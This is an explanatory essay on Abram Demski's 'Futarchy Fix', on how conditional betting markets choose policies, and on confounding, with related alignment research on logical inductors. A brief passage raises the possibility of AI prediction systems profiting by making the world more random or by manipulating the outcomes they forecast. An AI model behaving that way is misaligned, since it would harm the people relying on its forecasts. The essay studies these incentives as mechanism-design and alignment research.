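# Abram Demski's "Futarchy Fix" and confounding in decision markets

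## What is "Futarchy Fix", and is it about confounding?

"Futarchy Fix" is an essay on government by betting market that Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, posted online on 30 May 2017. In futarchy, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, citizens vote on what they want for their country, and betting markets choose the policies for getting it. Demski describes two ways such a government could fail the people it serves and suggests repairs. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight credited the essay with a different objection, based on confounding, which is a link between a decision and an outcome that comes from something other than the decision's effect. The essay does not state or answer that objection.

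### How a market can choose a policy

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose people in a town trade contracts that pay $1 if local unemployment is below 5% three years from now, and the price is 50¢. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects an average payout of 60¢ per contract and buys, while one who thinks it is 40% sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price settles where the money on the two sides balances, and an observer can read 50¢ as a probability of roughly 50%. The price is only an approximate probability because traders who dislike risk pay a bit less than a contract is worth on average, and because a market with few traders reflects few opinions.

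Now suppose the town council is considering a tram line. The organisers of the market add a conditional bet. It too pays $1 if unemployment is below 5%, but if the council does not build the tram, the organisers cancel every trade and return the money. Someone who buys at 55¢ makes 45¢ if the council builds and unemployment is low, loses 55¢ if the council builds and unemployment is not low, and gets the 55¢ back if there is no tram. Write q for the chance that the council builds, and r for the chance of low unemployment in the cases where it does. The buyer's expected profit, in dollars, is

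q × (r − 0.55) + (1 − q) × 0 = q(r − 0.55).

The chance of a tram, q, affects the size of this profit but not its sign. Buying pays if r is above 55% and selling pays if r is below it, so the price should settle near r whether or not anyone expects the tram. (If q is tiny, the reward for getting r right is tiny as well.)

A decision market is a set of these bets, one for each option. Here the organisers would open a second market, in which trades stand only if the council rejects the tram. Suppose its price is 45¢. The prices then suggest a 55% chance of low unemployment with the tram and a 45% chance without it, so a council that follows the market would build the tram. The profit or loss on each contract is as follows.

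| What happens | Contract that needs the tram, bought at 55¢ | Contract that needs no tram, bought at 45¢ |
|---|---|---|
| Tram, unemployment below 5% | gain of 45¢ | refund |
| Tram, unemployment 5% or more | loss of 55¢ | refund |
| No tram, unemployment below 5% | refund | gain of 55¢ |
| No tram, unemployment 5% or more | refund | loss of 45¢ |

Whatever the council does, one of the two markets ends in refunds, and nobody finds out whether its price was right.

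Hanson published the idea of decision markets in 1999. His main example, as he recalls in *Futarchy Details*, was the effect on murder rates of laws that let people carry concealed guns. A year later he posted the first version of a paper that applied decision markets to a whole government. In futarchy, unlike in the tram example, voters decide what counts as a good outcome and the market's estimate is binding. In Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy*, elected representatives define and manage a measure of national welfare, which officials calculate after the fact. The measure might start with gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators bet on what the measure will be if a proposal passes and what it will be if it doesn't. When the market "clearly estimates" that the proposal would raise expected welfare, the proposal becomes law.

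Contracts in this scheme pay in proportion to measured welfare, so their prices are expected values rather than probabilities. If welfare contracts conditional on the bill passing trade at 110, and those conditional on it failing trade at 100, the bill passes. Hanson has also proposed milder versions, in which the prices serve only as advice to legislators or can only veto a bill.

Hanson's case for futarchy starts from the claim that governments, including democracies, often adopt policies that informed people already knew were bad. He thinks putting the experts in charge would not help, because they might then serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a market, people can make money by correcting a mistaken price, and those who only imagine they know better eventually run out of money. Hanson cites racetrack odds that improve on the predictions of racetrack experts,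 and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. But Demski worried about using prices to decide what to do, and in these examples the prices were only used as forecasts.

### Demski's two problems

Demski posted "Futarchy Fix" on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The Alignment Forum now holds the site's archive. The essay is listed on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for the related site LessWrong, with a date of 30 May 2017 and nine comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, included the essay among the forum's new posts in its July newsletter, which also announced Demski as one of four new full-time researchers.

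Demski proposes to view a working futarchy as an agent and to ask whether it is aligned with the interests of its constituents. The comparison is fairly natural, since market prices serve as the futarchy's beliefs, the welfare measure as its goal, and the rule that the better-priced policy becomes law as its way of choosing actions. Demski's two problems with alignment arise even if the voters have picked a good welfare measure, because both come from the betting.

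Demski calls the first of these the entropy-market problem. If a contract on some unlikely event costs 1¢ and pays $1, a person who can make the event happen gets back a hundred times the stake, while a person who can prevent it has to put up 99¢ to gain 1¢. Demski thinks this is bad by default, because unpredictable acts of destruction are easier to commit than unpredictable acts of creation, so a market open to everyone also lets people profit from causing harm. He proposes using deposits and loans to change how much money each side must put down.

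The second problem is human extinction. Nobody can collect on a bet after everyone is dead, so a trader has no reason to pay for a contract on extinction, however likely it is, and a government that relies on market prices would spend too little on preventing it. Demski suggests that some trusted procedure should judge the danger and settle the bets before the disaster happens. He credits "Scott" with the second problem and could not remember who had told him about the first.

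One of Demski's two reasons for working on the problem is practical. People were enthusiastic about futarchy, and there was an effort at the time to set it up for small and medium-sized groups. Hanson is more comfortable with modest applications of this kind, and in *Merkle's Futarchy* he prefers measures that follow from an organisation's purpose, such as attendance for a conference. To Demski, a misaligned futarchy seems less bad than a misaligned superhuman AI, and possibly better than the misaligned markets people already live with. He also suggests, with a question mark, that the people in a futarchy could presumably stop if it went wrong. Still, he thinks it would be good to solve the problem before it arises.

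The other reason is that futarchy might be an easier version of the AI alignment problem, so studying it could teach us something about the harder one. It might also bear on that problem directly. MIRI's researchers were then studying logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simple trading programs. A decision procedure built on a logical inductor looks much like a futarchy, with programs in place of citizens.

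Under this second heading Demski introduces what he calls directionality, an idea he takes from a paper by the philosophers Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein. Rationality may require that two things match, but there can be a right and a wrong way to achieve this. We want a trader's bets to fit the facts. A trader can learn the facts and adjust the bets, or place the bets and then change the facts to fit them, and a prediction market pays for both. Causal decision theory holds that one should choose the act with the best effects. Demski hoped that a better account of direction would help extend this theory to counterfactuals about mathematics and computation, which are claims about what would have followed if a calculation had come out differently.

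### Where confounding comes in

This is the closest the essay comes to confounding, the objection that Dynomight later found in it. The two problems are different, though easy to confuse because both concern causes and markets. Suppose the tram has no effect on jobs, but the council knows privately whether a large employer is coming to town and will build the tram only if it is. The chance of low unemployment is 55% with the employer and 45% without it. Traders who understand the situation will price the two conditional contracts at 55¢ and 45¢, the same as before, and the tram will look like a way to create jobs.

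Nobody in this example has manipulated anything, and every trader is right about the odds. The formula for the conditional bet rewards a correct estimate of r, the chance of low unemployment in the cases where the council builds, and r includes whatever the decision to build reveals about the town. In confounding, a third factor influences both the decision and the outcome, and the bettors only report the resulting correlation, whereas in Demski's entropy-market problem a bettor changes the event.

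Demski's two problems are distinct from confounding because they can arise without a decision. A market on whether a politician will die this year has the entropy-market problem, and a market on extinction has the second problem, even if no policy depends on either price. Confounding needs a decision because it is a mistake about what the decision does.

The essay does discuss conditional bets, mainly in a passage on inflation. If money will be worth half as much when an event occurs, the payout from a contract on that event is worth only half its face value to the buyer, so the price understates the event's probability. Demski suggests correcting for this by using bets on the value of money that hold only if the event occurs. The plain conditional estimate is right for this purpose, because it doesn't matter whether the event causes the fall in the value of money or merely coincides with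 it. Demski doesn't distinguish between the two, and he designed neither of his repairs with that distinction in mind.

Readers in 2017 also do not seem to have taken the essay to be about confounding, judging by the discussion from those weeks. In the comments, they discussed extinction and the cost of manipulating events. They also raised a complaint that Demski had not, that a rich bettor can stop a policy from ever being tried by betting against it, and then get the money back. Three days after the essay appeared, Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the forum, posted *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, which is about how little a market disciplines people who underrate the risk of extinction.

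### How the essay acquired the credit

The association with confounding dates from 2025, when Dynomight published "Futarchy's fundamental flaw", which argues that conditional markets reveal which outcomes go with which decisions rather than what the decisions cause. Dynomight named Hanson and Anders_H as predecessors there. Hanson had warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision makers know things that traders do not, and Anders_H had made the point more generally in 2015.

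A commenter then suggested further reading in two groups. The first, labelled as making the same or a similar point, contained a 2017 post by Caspar Oesterheld and a 2024 post by a writer called philh. Oesterheld argues that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The second group, for readers who wanted to know about "some other issues" with futarchy, contained "Futarchy Fix" and *Issues with Futarchy*, a 2021 post by a writer called Lizka. The commenter was right to put Demski's essay in the second group.

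On 14 August 2025 Dynomight returned to the subject and wrote that "essentially the same point" had come earlier from Anders_H in 2015, Demski in 2017 and Lizka in 2021. The commenter had listed Demski and Lizka under "other issues" and Oesterheld for the point itself, but Dynomight leaves out Oesterheld. Dynomight probably mixed up the two halves of the reading list or one 2017 post with another, though this is a guess. Lizka still deserves the credit, because she noted that traders might treat a board's decision to keep its chief executive as a sign that the board had learned something good. Dynomight's post also misdates Hanson's proposal of futarchy to 2007, some seven years after he first posted the paper.

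The credit to Demski spread further because Hanson quoted the passage at length in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight. He quoted it for the examples that follow, and he neither confirms nor disputes what it attributes to Demski, so his reply is not independent evidence for the attribution. The critical essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives a better list of earlier work, citing Anders_H for 2015, Oesterheld for 2017 and Dynomight from 2022 onward.

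Even if the reading of Demski were correct, 2017 would not be especially early. Hanson reports that he considered a closely related problem, which he called "decision selection bias", from the start, and discussed it in a talk at George Mason University on 12 October 1999 and in two 2006 papers.

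## Can a market stop rewarding people who cause rare events?

A market can only partly stop rewarding people who cause rare events. If a contract that pays $1 when a rare event happens costs 10¢, someone who can cause the event makes a return on investment (ROI) of 900%. Someone who can prevent it bets 90¢ the other way to get $1, and makes 11%. Demski, who calls this "a market for purchasing chaos and havoc", found ways to bring the return on causing a rare event down to the return on preventing one, but a person who can cause the event still makes a profit.

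Most research on cheating in prediction markets concerns something else, a trader who buys heavily to make the price itself misleading, perhaps so that a candidate looks stronger. Other traders can make money by pushing such a price back. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites laboratory markets that stayed accurate because traders discounted the manipulators' orders, and real attempts whose effects soon faded. That defence doesn't work against someone who forces the event, because the high price is then correct. (The futarchy exploit is different again, since it manipulates the decision and not the outcome.)

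### Fitting the bet to the world

Demski treats the problem as a case of directionality, which concerns which of two things should be made to match the other. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein explain the idea with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter but the basket holds margarine, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't fix it. If the detective's notes say butter, the mistake is in the notes. Desires are like the list, because we act to make the world match them, while beliefs are like the notes and should match the world.

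They then discuss a puzzle by Hilary Greaves in which getting this backwards makes someone more accurate overall. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten come out. One obviously false belief would therefore let her be exactly right about the other ten children. Her expected total squared error is 2.5 if she believes the truth and only 1 if she believes the falsehood.

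Konek and Levinstein answer that we should judge actions by what they cause and beliefs by how well they fit the facts. If accuracy is all Emily wants, talking herself into the false belief may be an effective action, but the belief is still irrational. Payouts in a prediction market don't distinguish the action from the belief. Demski says his repairs don't remove the value of betting on events one can manipulate, but are meant to limit the return.

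### Three definitions of even-handed

Demski wants the market to reward people equally for causing an event and for preventing it, and he gives three possible definitions of this. All three compare returns without accounting for how hard the event is to cause or prevent.

- **Small shifts.** Making the event slightly more likely should be worth as much as making it slightly less likely. Demski's reason is that nobody can cause or prevent an event with complete certainty.
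- **Forcing.** Making the event happen should be worth as much as preventing it, so that a would-be assassin has the same incentive as a would-be bodyguard. Demski finds this the most obvious definition.
- **Log-odds.** The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and adding a fixed amount to their logarithm multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. On this definition doubling the odds should be worth as much as halving them, which Demski guesses is about equally difficult.

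He offers a scheme for each of the first two and leaves the log-odds definition open.

### Deposits and loans

A market can lower a bettor's rate of return without changing the expected profit by requiring more money up front. Demski calls the extra money a reserve, and the bettor gets it back whatever happens. In his example, a bettor who thinks an event has a 20% chance buys a 10¢ contract and expects a profit of 10¢, a return of 100%. If the market also requires a 50¢ reserve, the expected profit is still 10¢ but the bettor puts up 60¢, so the return is about 17%.

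For an event with a price p below 50¢, Demski sets the reserve at 1 − 2p. The bettor's total outlay is then

p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p,

the same as the outlay on the other side. (The post has a minus sign in place of the plus, which at a price of 10¢ would give −70¢. Its answer, 1 − p, is right.) Someone who can raise the chance of the event by x expects a profit of x on each contract, and so a return of x/(1 − p). Someone who can lower the chance by x gets the same return by betting against the event. The scheme therefore meets the small-shift definition.

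It doesn't meet the forcing definition. At a price of 10¢, a person who forces the event raises its chance by 90 percentage points and earns a 100% return, while a person who prevents it can lower the chance by only 10 points and earns 11%.

To close this gap, Demski lets the reserve go negative, making it a loan to the bettor. If a contract against the event costs 90¢, the reserve is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, so the bettor borrows 80¢ and puts down 10¢. If the event doesn't happen, the contract pays $1, and the bettor repays the 80¢ and keeps 20¢, a 100% return on the 10¢. If the event happens, the bettor gets nothing and still owes 80¢. Each side puts down what it stands to win, so forcing the event and preventing it both return 100% at every price.

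The table applies Demski's formulas to a price of 10¢. The last two rows give the expected return on changing the event's chance by one percentage point.

| | Ordinary market | Reserve only | Reserve and loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlay, betting on the event | 10¢ | 90¢ | 90¢ |
| Outlay, betting against it | 90¢ | 90¢ | 10¢ |
| Return on forcing the event | 900% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on preventing it | 11% | 11% | 100% |
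| Return on raising its chance by one point | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Return on lowering its chance by one point | 1.1% | 1.1% | 10% |

The loan violates the small-shift definition, as the last column shows, though Demski doesn't mention this. With the loan, a person with a little influence earns nine times as much by making the event less likely as by making it more likely, the reverse of an ordinary market. This incentive may be welcome if the event is an assassination, but not if it is a cure for a disease.

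### Why the log-odds version can't work

Demski had not figured out whether any scheme could satisfy the log-odds definition. A short calculation, which is not in his post, shows that a reserve based on the price alone can't satisfy it.

The two returns are equal when the outlays on the two sides are in the same ratio as the changes in probability that the two bettors can bring about. Adding x to the log-odds multiplies the odds by eˣ, and this raises the chance of the event by

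p(1 − p)(eˣ − 1) / (1 − p + peˣ).

Subtracting x lowers the chance by

p(1 − p)(eˣ − 1) / ((1 − p)eˣ + p).

Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of outlays that the definition requires:

((1 − p)eˣ + p) / (1 − p + peˣ).

This depends on x, the size of the shift. At a price of 10¢, doubling the odds raises the chance from 10% to 18.2%, and halving them lowers it to 5.3%. People betting on the event should then stake 1.73 times as much as people betting against it. For a tenfold change in the odds, the ratio is 4.8. As the shift gets smaller, the ratio approaches 1, the value under the small-shift definition. As the shift gets larger, the ratio approaches 9, the value under the forcing definition. This matches Demski's description of the log-odds version as somewhere between the other two.

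The market's rules would have to account for how much influence each bettor has, which can't be worked out from the price. This isn't necessary at a price of 50¢, where the ratio is 1 for every shift. At other prices, a designer could equalise returns for one size of shift chosen in advance. For doubling and halving at 10¢, for example, the designer could charge one side 90¢ and the other 52¢, but bettors with more or less influence than that would still face unequal returns.

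### What a manipulator can still earn

The more serious problem with the two working schemes is that they reduce a manipulator's rate of return but not the profit. In an ordinary market, a person who buys 10,000 contracts at 10¢ and forces the event makes $9,000 on an outlay of $1,000. With the reserve, the same person makes $9,000 on an outlay of $9,000. This holds back a manipulator who is short of money, but a rich one loses only the use of the deposit until the bet settles. The reserve also lowers the return for honest forecasters of rare events, which Demski regrets.

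Being short of money may not hinder a manipulator much either. Demski points out that the bettor is certain to get the reserve back, so an outside lender might supply it for a small fee. The manipulator would then put down only 10¢ again and earn nearly 900%.

Demski thinks the loan scheme partly solves this problem, because the loan can come from the other side's reserve. At a price of 10¢, the two sides together put down $1. If the event happens, the winner should receive $1.80, and the missing 80¢ has to come from the loser. If the loser defaults, the winner gets only $1 after putting down 90¢, so the return on forcing the event falls from 100% to 11%. He admits this is not very nice to people who bet on unlikely events, but he expects it to make outside lenders more hesitant.

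It probably wouldn't, at least if the market deducts the loan from a winner's payout. When the event doesn't happen, the market can return the 80¢ from the other side's winnings. When the event happens and the loser defaults, the bettor still collects $1. Either way, the proceeds are enough to repay an outside lender who supplied the 80¢ and has first claim on them.

Default would also distort the price. If everyone expected losers to default, the bet at 10¢ would be an even bet, 10¢ against 10¢, and only someone who thought the event more likely than not would have reason to buy. The market could require collateral for the loan, but a bettor who locks up 80¢ as collateral has put down 90¢ in all, so the return on preventing the event is back to 11%.

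One commenter on the post wanted to reintroduce the cost of changing an event's probability, which Demski had set aside. People will interfere if they gain more from their bets than the interference costs them. The commenter suggested the Fisher information metric, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as a crude guide to that cost. For an event with a 10% chance, certainty is about four times as far away as impossibility under this metric. The profit on a contract is nine times as large for forcing the event as for preventing it, so by this rough guide, forcing it still earns more for the effort, with or without a reserve.

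### Paying people when nothing happens

Demski thought a futarchy might go beyond even-handedness and raise the returns on events its citizens want, but he hadn't explored this. In the comments he linked to a thesis by Peng Shi, which he hadn't yet read but thought probably treated the problem more thoroughly than he did. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) had a similar aim in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. They note that a market on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage. They study payment rules that are "principal-aligned", meaning that the rules give forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of the principal, the person who wants the forecast.

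A simple example shows that such rules are possible. Suppose a company pays a forecaster $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. A forecaster who honestly reports a 10% chance of sabotage expects 91¢. One who commits the sabotage and forecasts it with certainty gets $1, which is 9¢ more. Suppose the company then adds a $1 bonus if no sabotage occurs. The honest forecaster now expects $1.81, while the saboteur still gets $1. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, reporting honestly still maximizes the forecaster's expected pay.

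However, Shi and his co-authors show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. This is probably because anyone who might be able to cause the event needs their own bonus. Demski's schemes need no subsidy because money only moves between the bettors. But this also means they can't remove the incentive to cause the event, since whoever has bet on it gains when it happens.

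A simpler solution is to leave out dangerous questions. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, would not have allowed bets on the place or timing of attacks. Journalists caricatured it as "terrorism futures", and it never opened. Leaving out dangerous questions would be harder in a futarchy, because its main contracts are on national welfare, and a saboteur who has bet on low welfare could profit from almost any large disaster.

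### When the traders decide the outcome

Sometimes the people with the best information also decide what happens, as when engineers bet on the release date of their own product. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) models this with two players, Alice and Bob. Each has a private opinion, either 0 or 1. Alice trades first, Bob may or may not trade after her, and then both vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes for his private opinion.

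When Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice can collude without having to talk. Under one widely used pricing rule, Alice moves the price from 50¢ to 20¢ or 80¢, Bob pushes it the rest of the way to 0 or $1, and both vote to match. Alice takes about 68% of the joint profit. The final price predicts the votes perfectly even though the traders rigged them, and nobody can learn Bob's opinion from it.

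When Bob is likely enough to stay out, Alice has to estimate his honest vote, and her price then reflects what she knows. In two of the paper's examples with this pricing rule, prices become informative only when the chance that Bob stays out exceeds 83% in one and 96% in the other.

The people who settle bets face a similar temptation. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that an arbiter who holds contracts that pay out if an event happens has a reason to report that it happened, even if it didn't. The paper derives conditions under which paying arbiters from trading fees can keep them truthful.

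Researchers have met the same problem in designing AI systems that make predictions. In the discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a commenter described the entropy-market problem without having a name for it, asking whether competing predictors might gain by making the world more random. The author replied that the proposed scoring rules also prevent this. Demski later wrote a story about a prediction machine, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic".

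### A weather sensor in Paris

In April 2026, users of Polymarket, an online betting platform, won bets on two unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. The readings came from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, Polymarket had shown a chance of less than 1%, and an unknown user made around $34,000. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting volume was more than double the usual level for such contracts that month.

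Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint about tampering after finding physical signs of it on an instrument and analysing the sensor data. French police were investigating by 23 April, but the use of a hairdryer is only an allegation, and Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) still mentioned a lucky coincidence as one possibility that day.

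If someone did rig the sensor, the case fits Demski's description well. At 1¢ a contract, a profit of $34,000 would have required a stake of about $343. Demski's reserve would have raised the stake to $34,000. That might have deterred a person with a few hundred dollars, but these were bets on a single day's temperature, so anyone able to find the money would very soon have doubled it. A second sensor would probably have protected the market better, because the culprit only had to warm one instrument, and Demski's schemes don't make that harder.

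The problem can also occur when the event isn't rare. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines Polymarket bets on cryptocurrencies, where a trader can try to move the price of the coin that settles the bet. The paper finds that such manipulation takes money from ordinary traders and makes prices in the coin market less informative. When such a bet trades at 50¢, a trader who buys either side and forces that outcome earns a 100% return. These equal returns are perfectly even-handed by all three of Demski's definitions, and his reserve, 1 − 2p, is zero.

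## How can a market settle bets whose outcome will never be seen?

The market's organisers need a substitute for the outcome. Nobody can collect on a bet on human extinction, and nobody learns how a policy would have turned out if the government never tries it. A trusted judge could settle both kinds of bet, but the price would then be a forecast of the judge's verdict. For untried policies, the organisers could instead write the rules so that a promising policy eventually gets a trial.

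### When money loses its value

Demski approaches extinction through a milder problem. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and money will buy half as much if it does. A trader who buys a $1 contract at price p stands to gain 1 − p, but in dollars worth only 50¢ each. The trader breaks even when

0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.8 × p,

so p is 1/9, or about 11%. The true odds are 1 to 4 and the market's odds are 1 to 8. In general, the market's odds are the true odds multiplied by v, the value of money if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't. An observer can recover the true odds by dividing by v, which Demski's conditional bets on the value of money would reveal. The market itself wouldn't have to change, because the correction is only a way of reading its prices.

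The correction fails when money becomes worthless. If v is 0.01, a 20% event trades at about a quarter of a cent. If v is zero, the price is zero whether the true chance is 1% or 90%, and the correction can't recover that chance because it would require dividing by zero.

One commenter on "Futarchy Fix" thought that ordinary markets should reveal the danger anyway. Suppose traders know of a 10% chance that everyone will die on a certain date. Perishable goods for delivery after that date should then cost 10% less, relative to goods delivered before it, because one time in ten nobody will be there to eat them. Durable goods should also change in price, depending on how fast they wear out. (The discount would show up only in contracts that people pay for in advance. If the buyer pays on delivery, extinction cancels both sides of the deal.)

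Demski wondered whether a futarchy could use these prices to estimate risk. A commenter replied that nobody could exploit the market if it got the risk wrong. A trader who sees a danger that others have missed can sell claims on next year's food and eat better this year. That is the trader's only gain if the world ends, and if it survives, the trader is poorer than the people who ignored the risk. In an ordinary market, traders who are right get richer and gain more influence over later prices, but here those who worried about the risk have lost money in every world that survives. The commenter also doubted that real markets pick up the risk, citing the behaviour of the Dow around the Cuban missile crisis.

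Paying out first doesn't help either. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes a contract on the claim that Bob is immortal. It pays $1 at once, and the holder must return the money if Bob dies. The price should equal the chance that he never dies. But a similar contract on the survival of humanity would be worth $1 at any level of risk, because if humanity died out, nobody would be left to collect the repayment.

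### A verdict before the disaster

Demski's idea of settling the bet while people are still alive comes from logical inductors. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a market with a stock for every sentence in a formal language, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The market is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

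This market pays out based on proofs, so it doesn't have to wait for events. It can also value bets that haven't been settled. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that if someone proves that at least one of two sentences is true, a trader with a share in each counts as having at least $1, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true. Traders may only make trades they could afford in every logically consistent world that fits the proofs so far.

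A government can't settle bets about nuclear war with proofs, so its trusted procedure would have to estimate the death toll from missiles, plagues, asteroids or AI. Demski points out that markets often depend on such procedures already. A bet on fundamental physics can't pay out directly on how a particle behaves, so it pays out when a suitable journal publishes the result. The market is useful because it can predict what the slower, more trusted procedure will conclude. Bettors could choose among several procedures for most contracts, but someone would have to pick one for the contracts that decide policy.

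This seems right, but it moves most of the difficulty to the judge. If traders expect the judge to overlook a danger, the contract will be cheap even if the danger is real. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue more generally that real markets on open-ended questions often predict whether someone will prove a claim rather than whether it is true. Demski admits that judging existential risk is hard and suggests starting with a minimal system and improving it.

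### The futarchy exploit

Traders can abuse the refunds on untried policies. Suppose the chance of low unemployment is again 55% with the tram and 45% without it, and a rich opponent of the tram sells tram contracts until their price falls to 40¢. Anyone who buys one at 40¢ has made a good bet, but the bet counts only if the council builds the tram. The council won't build it while the price is below 45¢, so the buyer and the opponent both get refunds, and the opponent can do the same thing next year.

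The attack carries some risk. If honest traders have enough money to push the price above 45¢, the council builds the tram and the opponent loses about 10¢ or 15¢ per contract on average. But if the opponent can outspend them, he loses only the use of his money while the market is open. The commenter who raised the attack called it "the futarchy exploit" and pointed out that it can also happen inside a logical inductor.

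Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, describes that case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). An agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount divided by ten, so 0.5 or 1. A logical inductor estimates the agent's expected utility for each choice, and the agent takes the $5 only if that estimate is higher. The agent should take the $10, but suppose one trader starts with most of the money. The trader uses conditional bets to hold the estimate for $5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for $10 at about 0, so the agent takes the $5. The bets about $5 were accurate, and the bets about $10 are void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and does the same in every round.

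The parallel with futarchy is exact, with void bets in place of refunds. The market still qualifies as a logical inductor because nobody can make unlimited profits from a price that never leads to a payout. Garrabrant shows only that at least one logical inductor behaves this way. One participant in the discussion, asked whether such a rich trader was representative, replied that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

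In this simple version, the agent could avoid the trap by proving what each choice yields and giving proven facts a probability of 1. Garrabrant is interested in agents that have to learn from experience because they can't find the proofs.

### Exploring at random

One obvious repair is to have the agent occasionally try every option. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an option whenever the market's probability that it will do so falls below some small number ε. The agent therefore sometimes takes the $10, and the rich trader loses money each time. Eventually the agent takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

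A commenter suggested a gentler method, giving money to traders who would keep the market's probability of each choice above ε. Another commenter explained that this wouldn't work because the manipulator loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

Real exploration can be dangerous, since an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try something disastrous. Garrabrant thinks the larger problem is that an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken for a reason. He changes the payoff to the amount taken plus 100 times the probability that the market gave to the agent taking the $5. (He also divides everything by 1,000, which makes no difference here.) This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's reward depends on what a predictor expected it to do. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are as follows.

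| Agent's habit | Payoff for taking $5 | Payoff for taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 in 99% of rounds | 104 | 109 |
| Takes $10 in 99% of rounds | 6 | 11 |

The agent finds that taking the $10 earns it 5 more than taking the $5, whatever its habit, because the market's prediction can't depend on when the agent will explore. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and earns about 11 per round, when a habit of taking the $5 would have earned about 104. A causal decision theorist could defend each choice of $10, since the prediction is already fixed by then, but the habit still leaves the agent worse off. Governments face a similar choice when they borrow. Lenders offer good terms to a country they expect to repay its debts, and a surprise default would look profitable every time the country tried one.

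### Letting supporters buy a trial

The commenter who described the exploit could see only one way around it, which is for the government to try a policy whenever enough people are willing to bet on it at sufficiently aggressive odds. This requires assuming that honest bettors, defined by the commenter as people who try to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, have enough money to trigger the trial. The commenter wanted someone to work out exactly how strong this assumption has to be.

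Suppose the council promises to build the tram if people stake $600,000 on low unemployment at 60¢ a contract. An opponent can no longer stop it by selling contracts, because that would only give the supporters someone to bet against. A construction firm could still get a useless tram built by buying the million contracts itself, but if the true chance of low unemployment is 45%, it would lose $150,000 on average. The firm may think the work is worth that price. The rule is still an improvement, because forcing a bad policy through is expensive, whereas blocking a good one used to cost almost nothing.

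### A market in policies

Another commenter proposed a market in which people put money on policies and not on forecasts. The model is EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when you only see the result of the option you chose. It works like this:

1. Give each option a weight, with all weights equal at first.
2. Choose an option at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. (Some versions add a little extra exploration.)
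3. Observe the loss from that option, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide it by the probability of having chosen it. Count the loss from every other option as zero.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), using the losses from step 3, where η is a small number that controls the speed of learning. Then choose again.

In the market version, each policy's weight is the amount of money backing it. When the chosen policy does badly compared with the best possible outcome, its backers lose money to the backers of the policies the government didn't choose.

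The division keeps a policy's backers from losing more just because the government uses that policy more often. Suppose policy A has a loss of 0.2 whenever it is used, policy B has a loss of 0.5, and A has 90% of the money, so the government uses it in nine rounds out of ten. Without the division, A's backers lose an average of 0.18 per round and B's backers lose an average of 0.05. A's backers lose more even though A is the better policy, and A's share of the money would drift down to about 71%. With the division, A's backers lose 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 each time A is used, and B's backers lose 0.5/0.1 = 5 each time B is used, so the averages per round are 0.2 and 0.5, the true losses.

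The exploit fails here because nobody can lower a policy's chances with a prediction that is never tested. An opponent of the policy has to put money behind an alternative, and loses some of it if the alternative does badly.

However, as the commenter said, investing is risky even for someone who knows exactly what will happen. Suppose the market in the example holds $1,000, η is 0.1, and the organisers rescale everyone's money after each round to keep the total the same. A's backers are right about the policies, but they lose about $2 whenever the government chooses A, which happens nine times out of ten, and gain about $37 when it chooses B.

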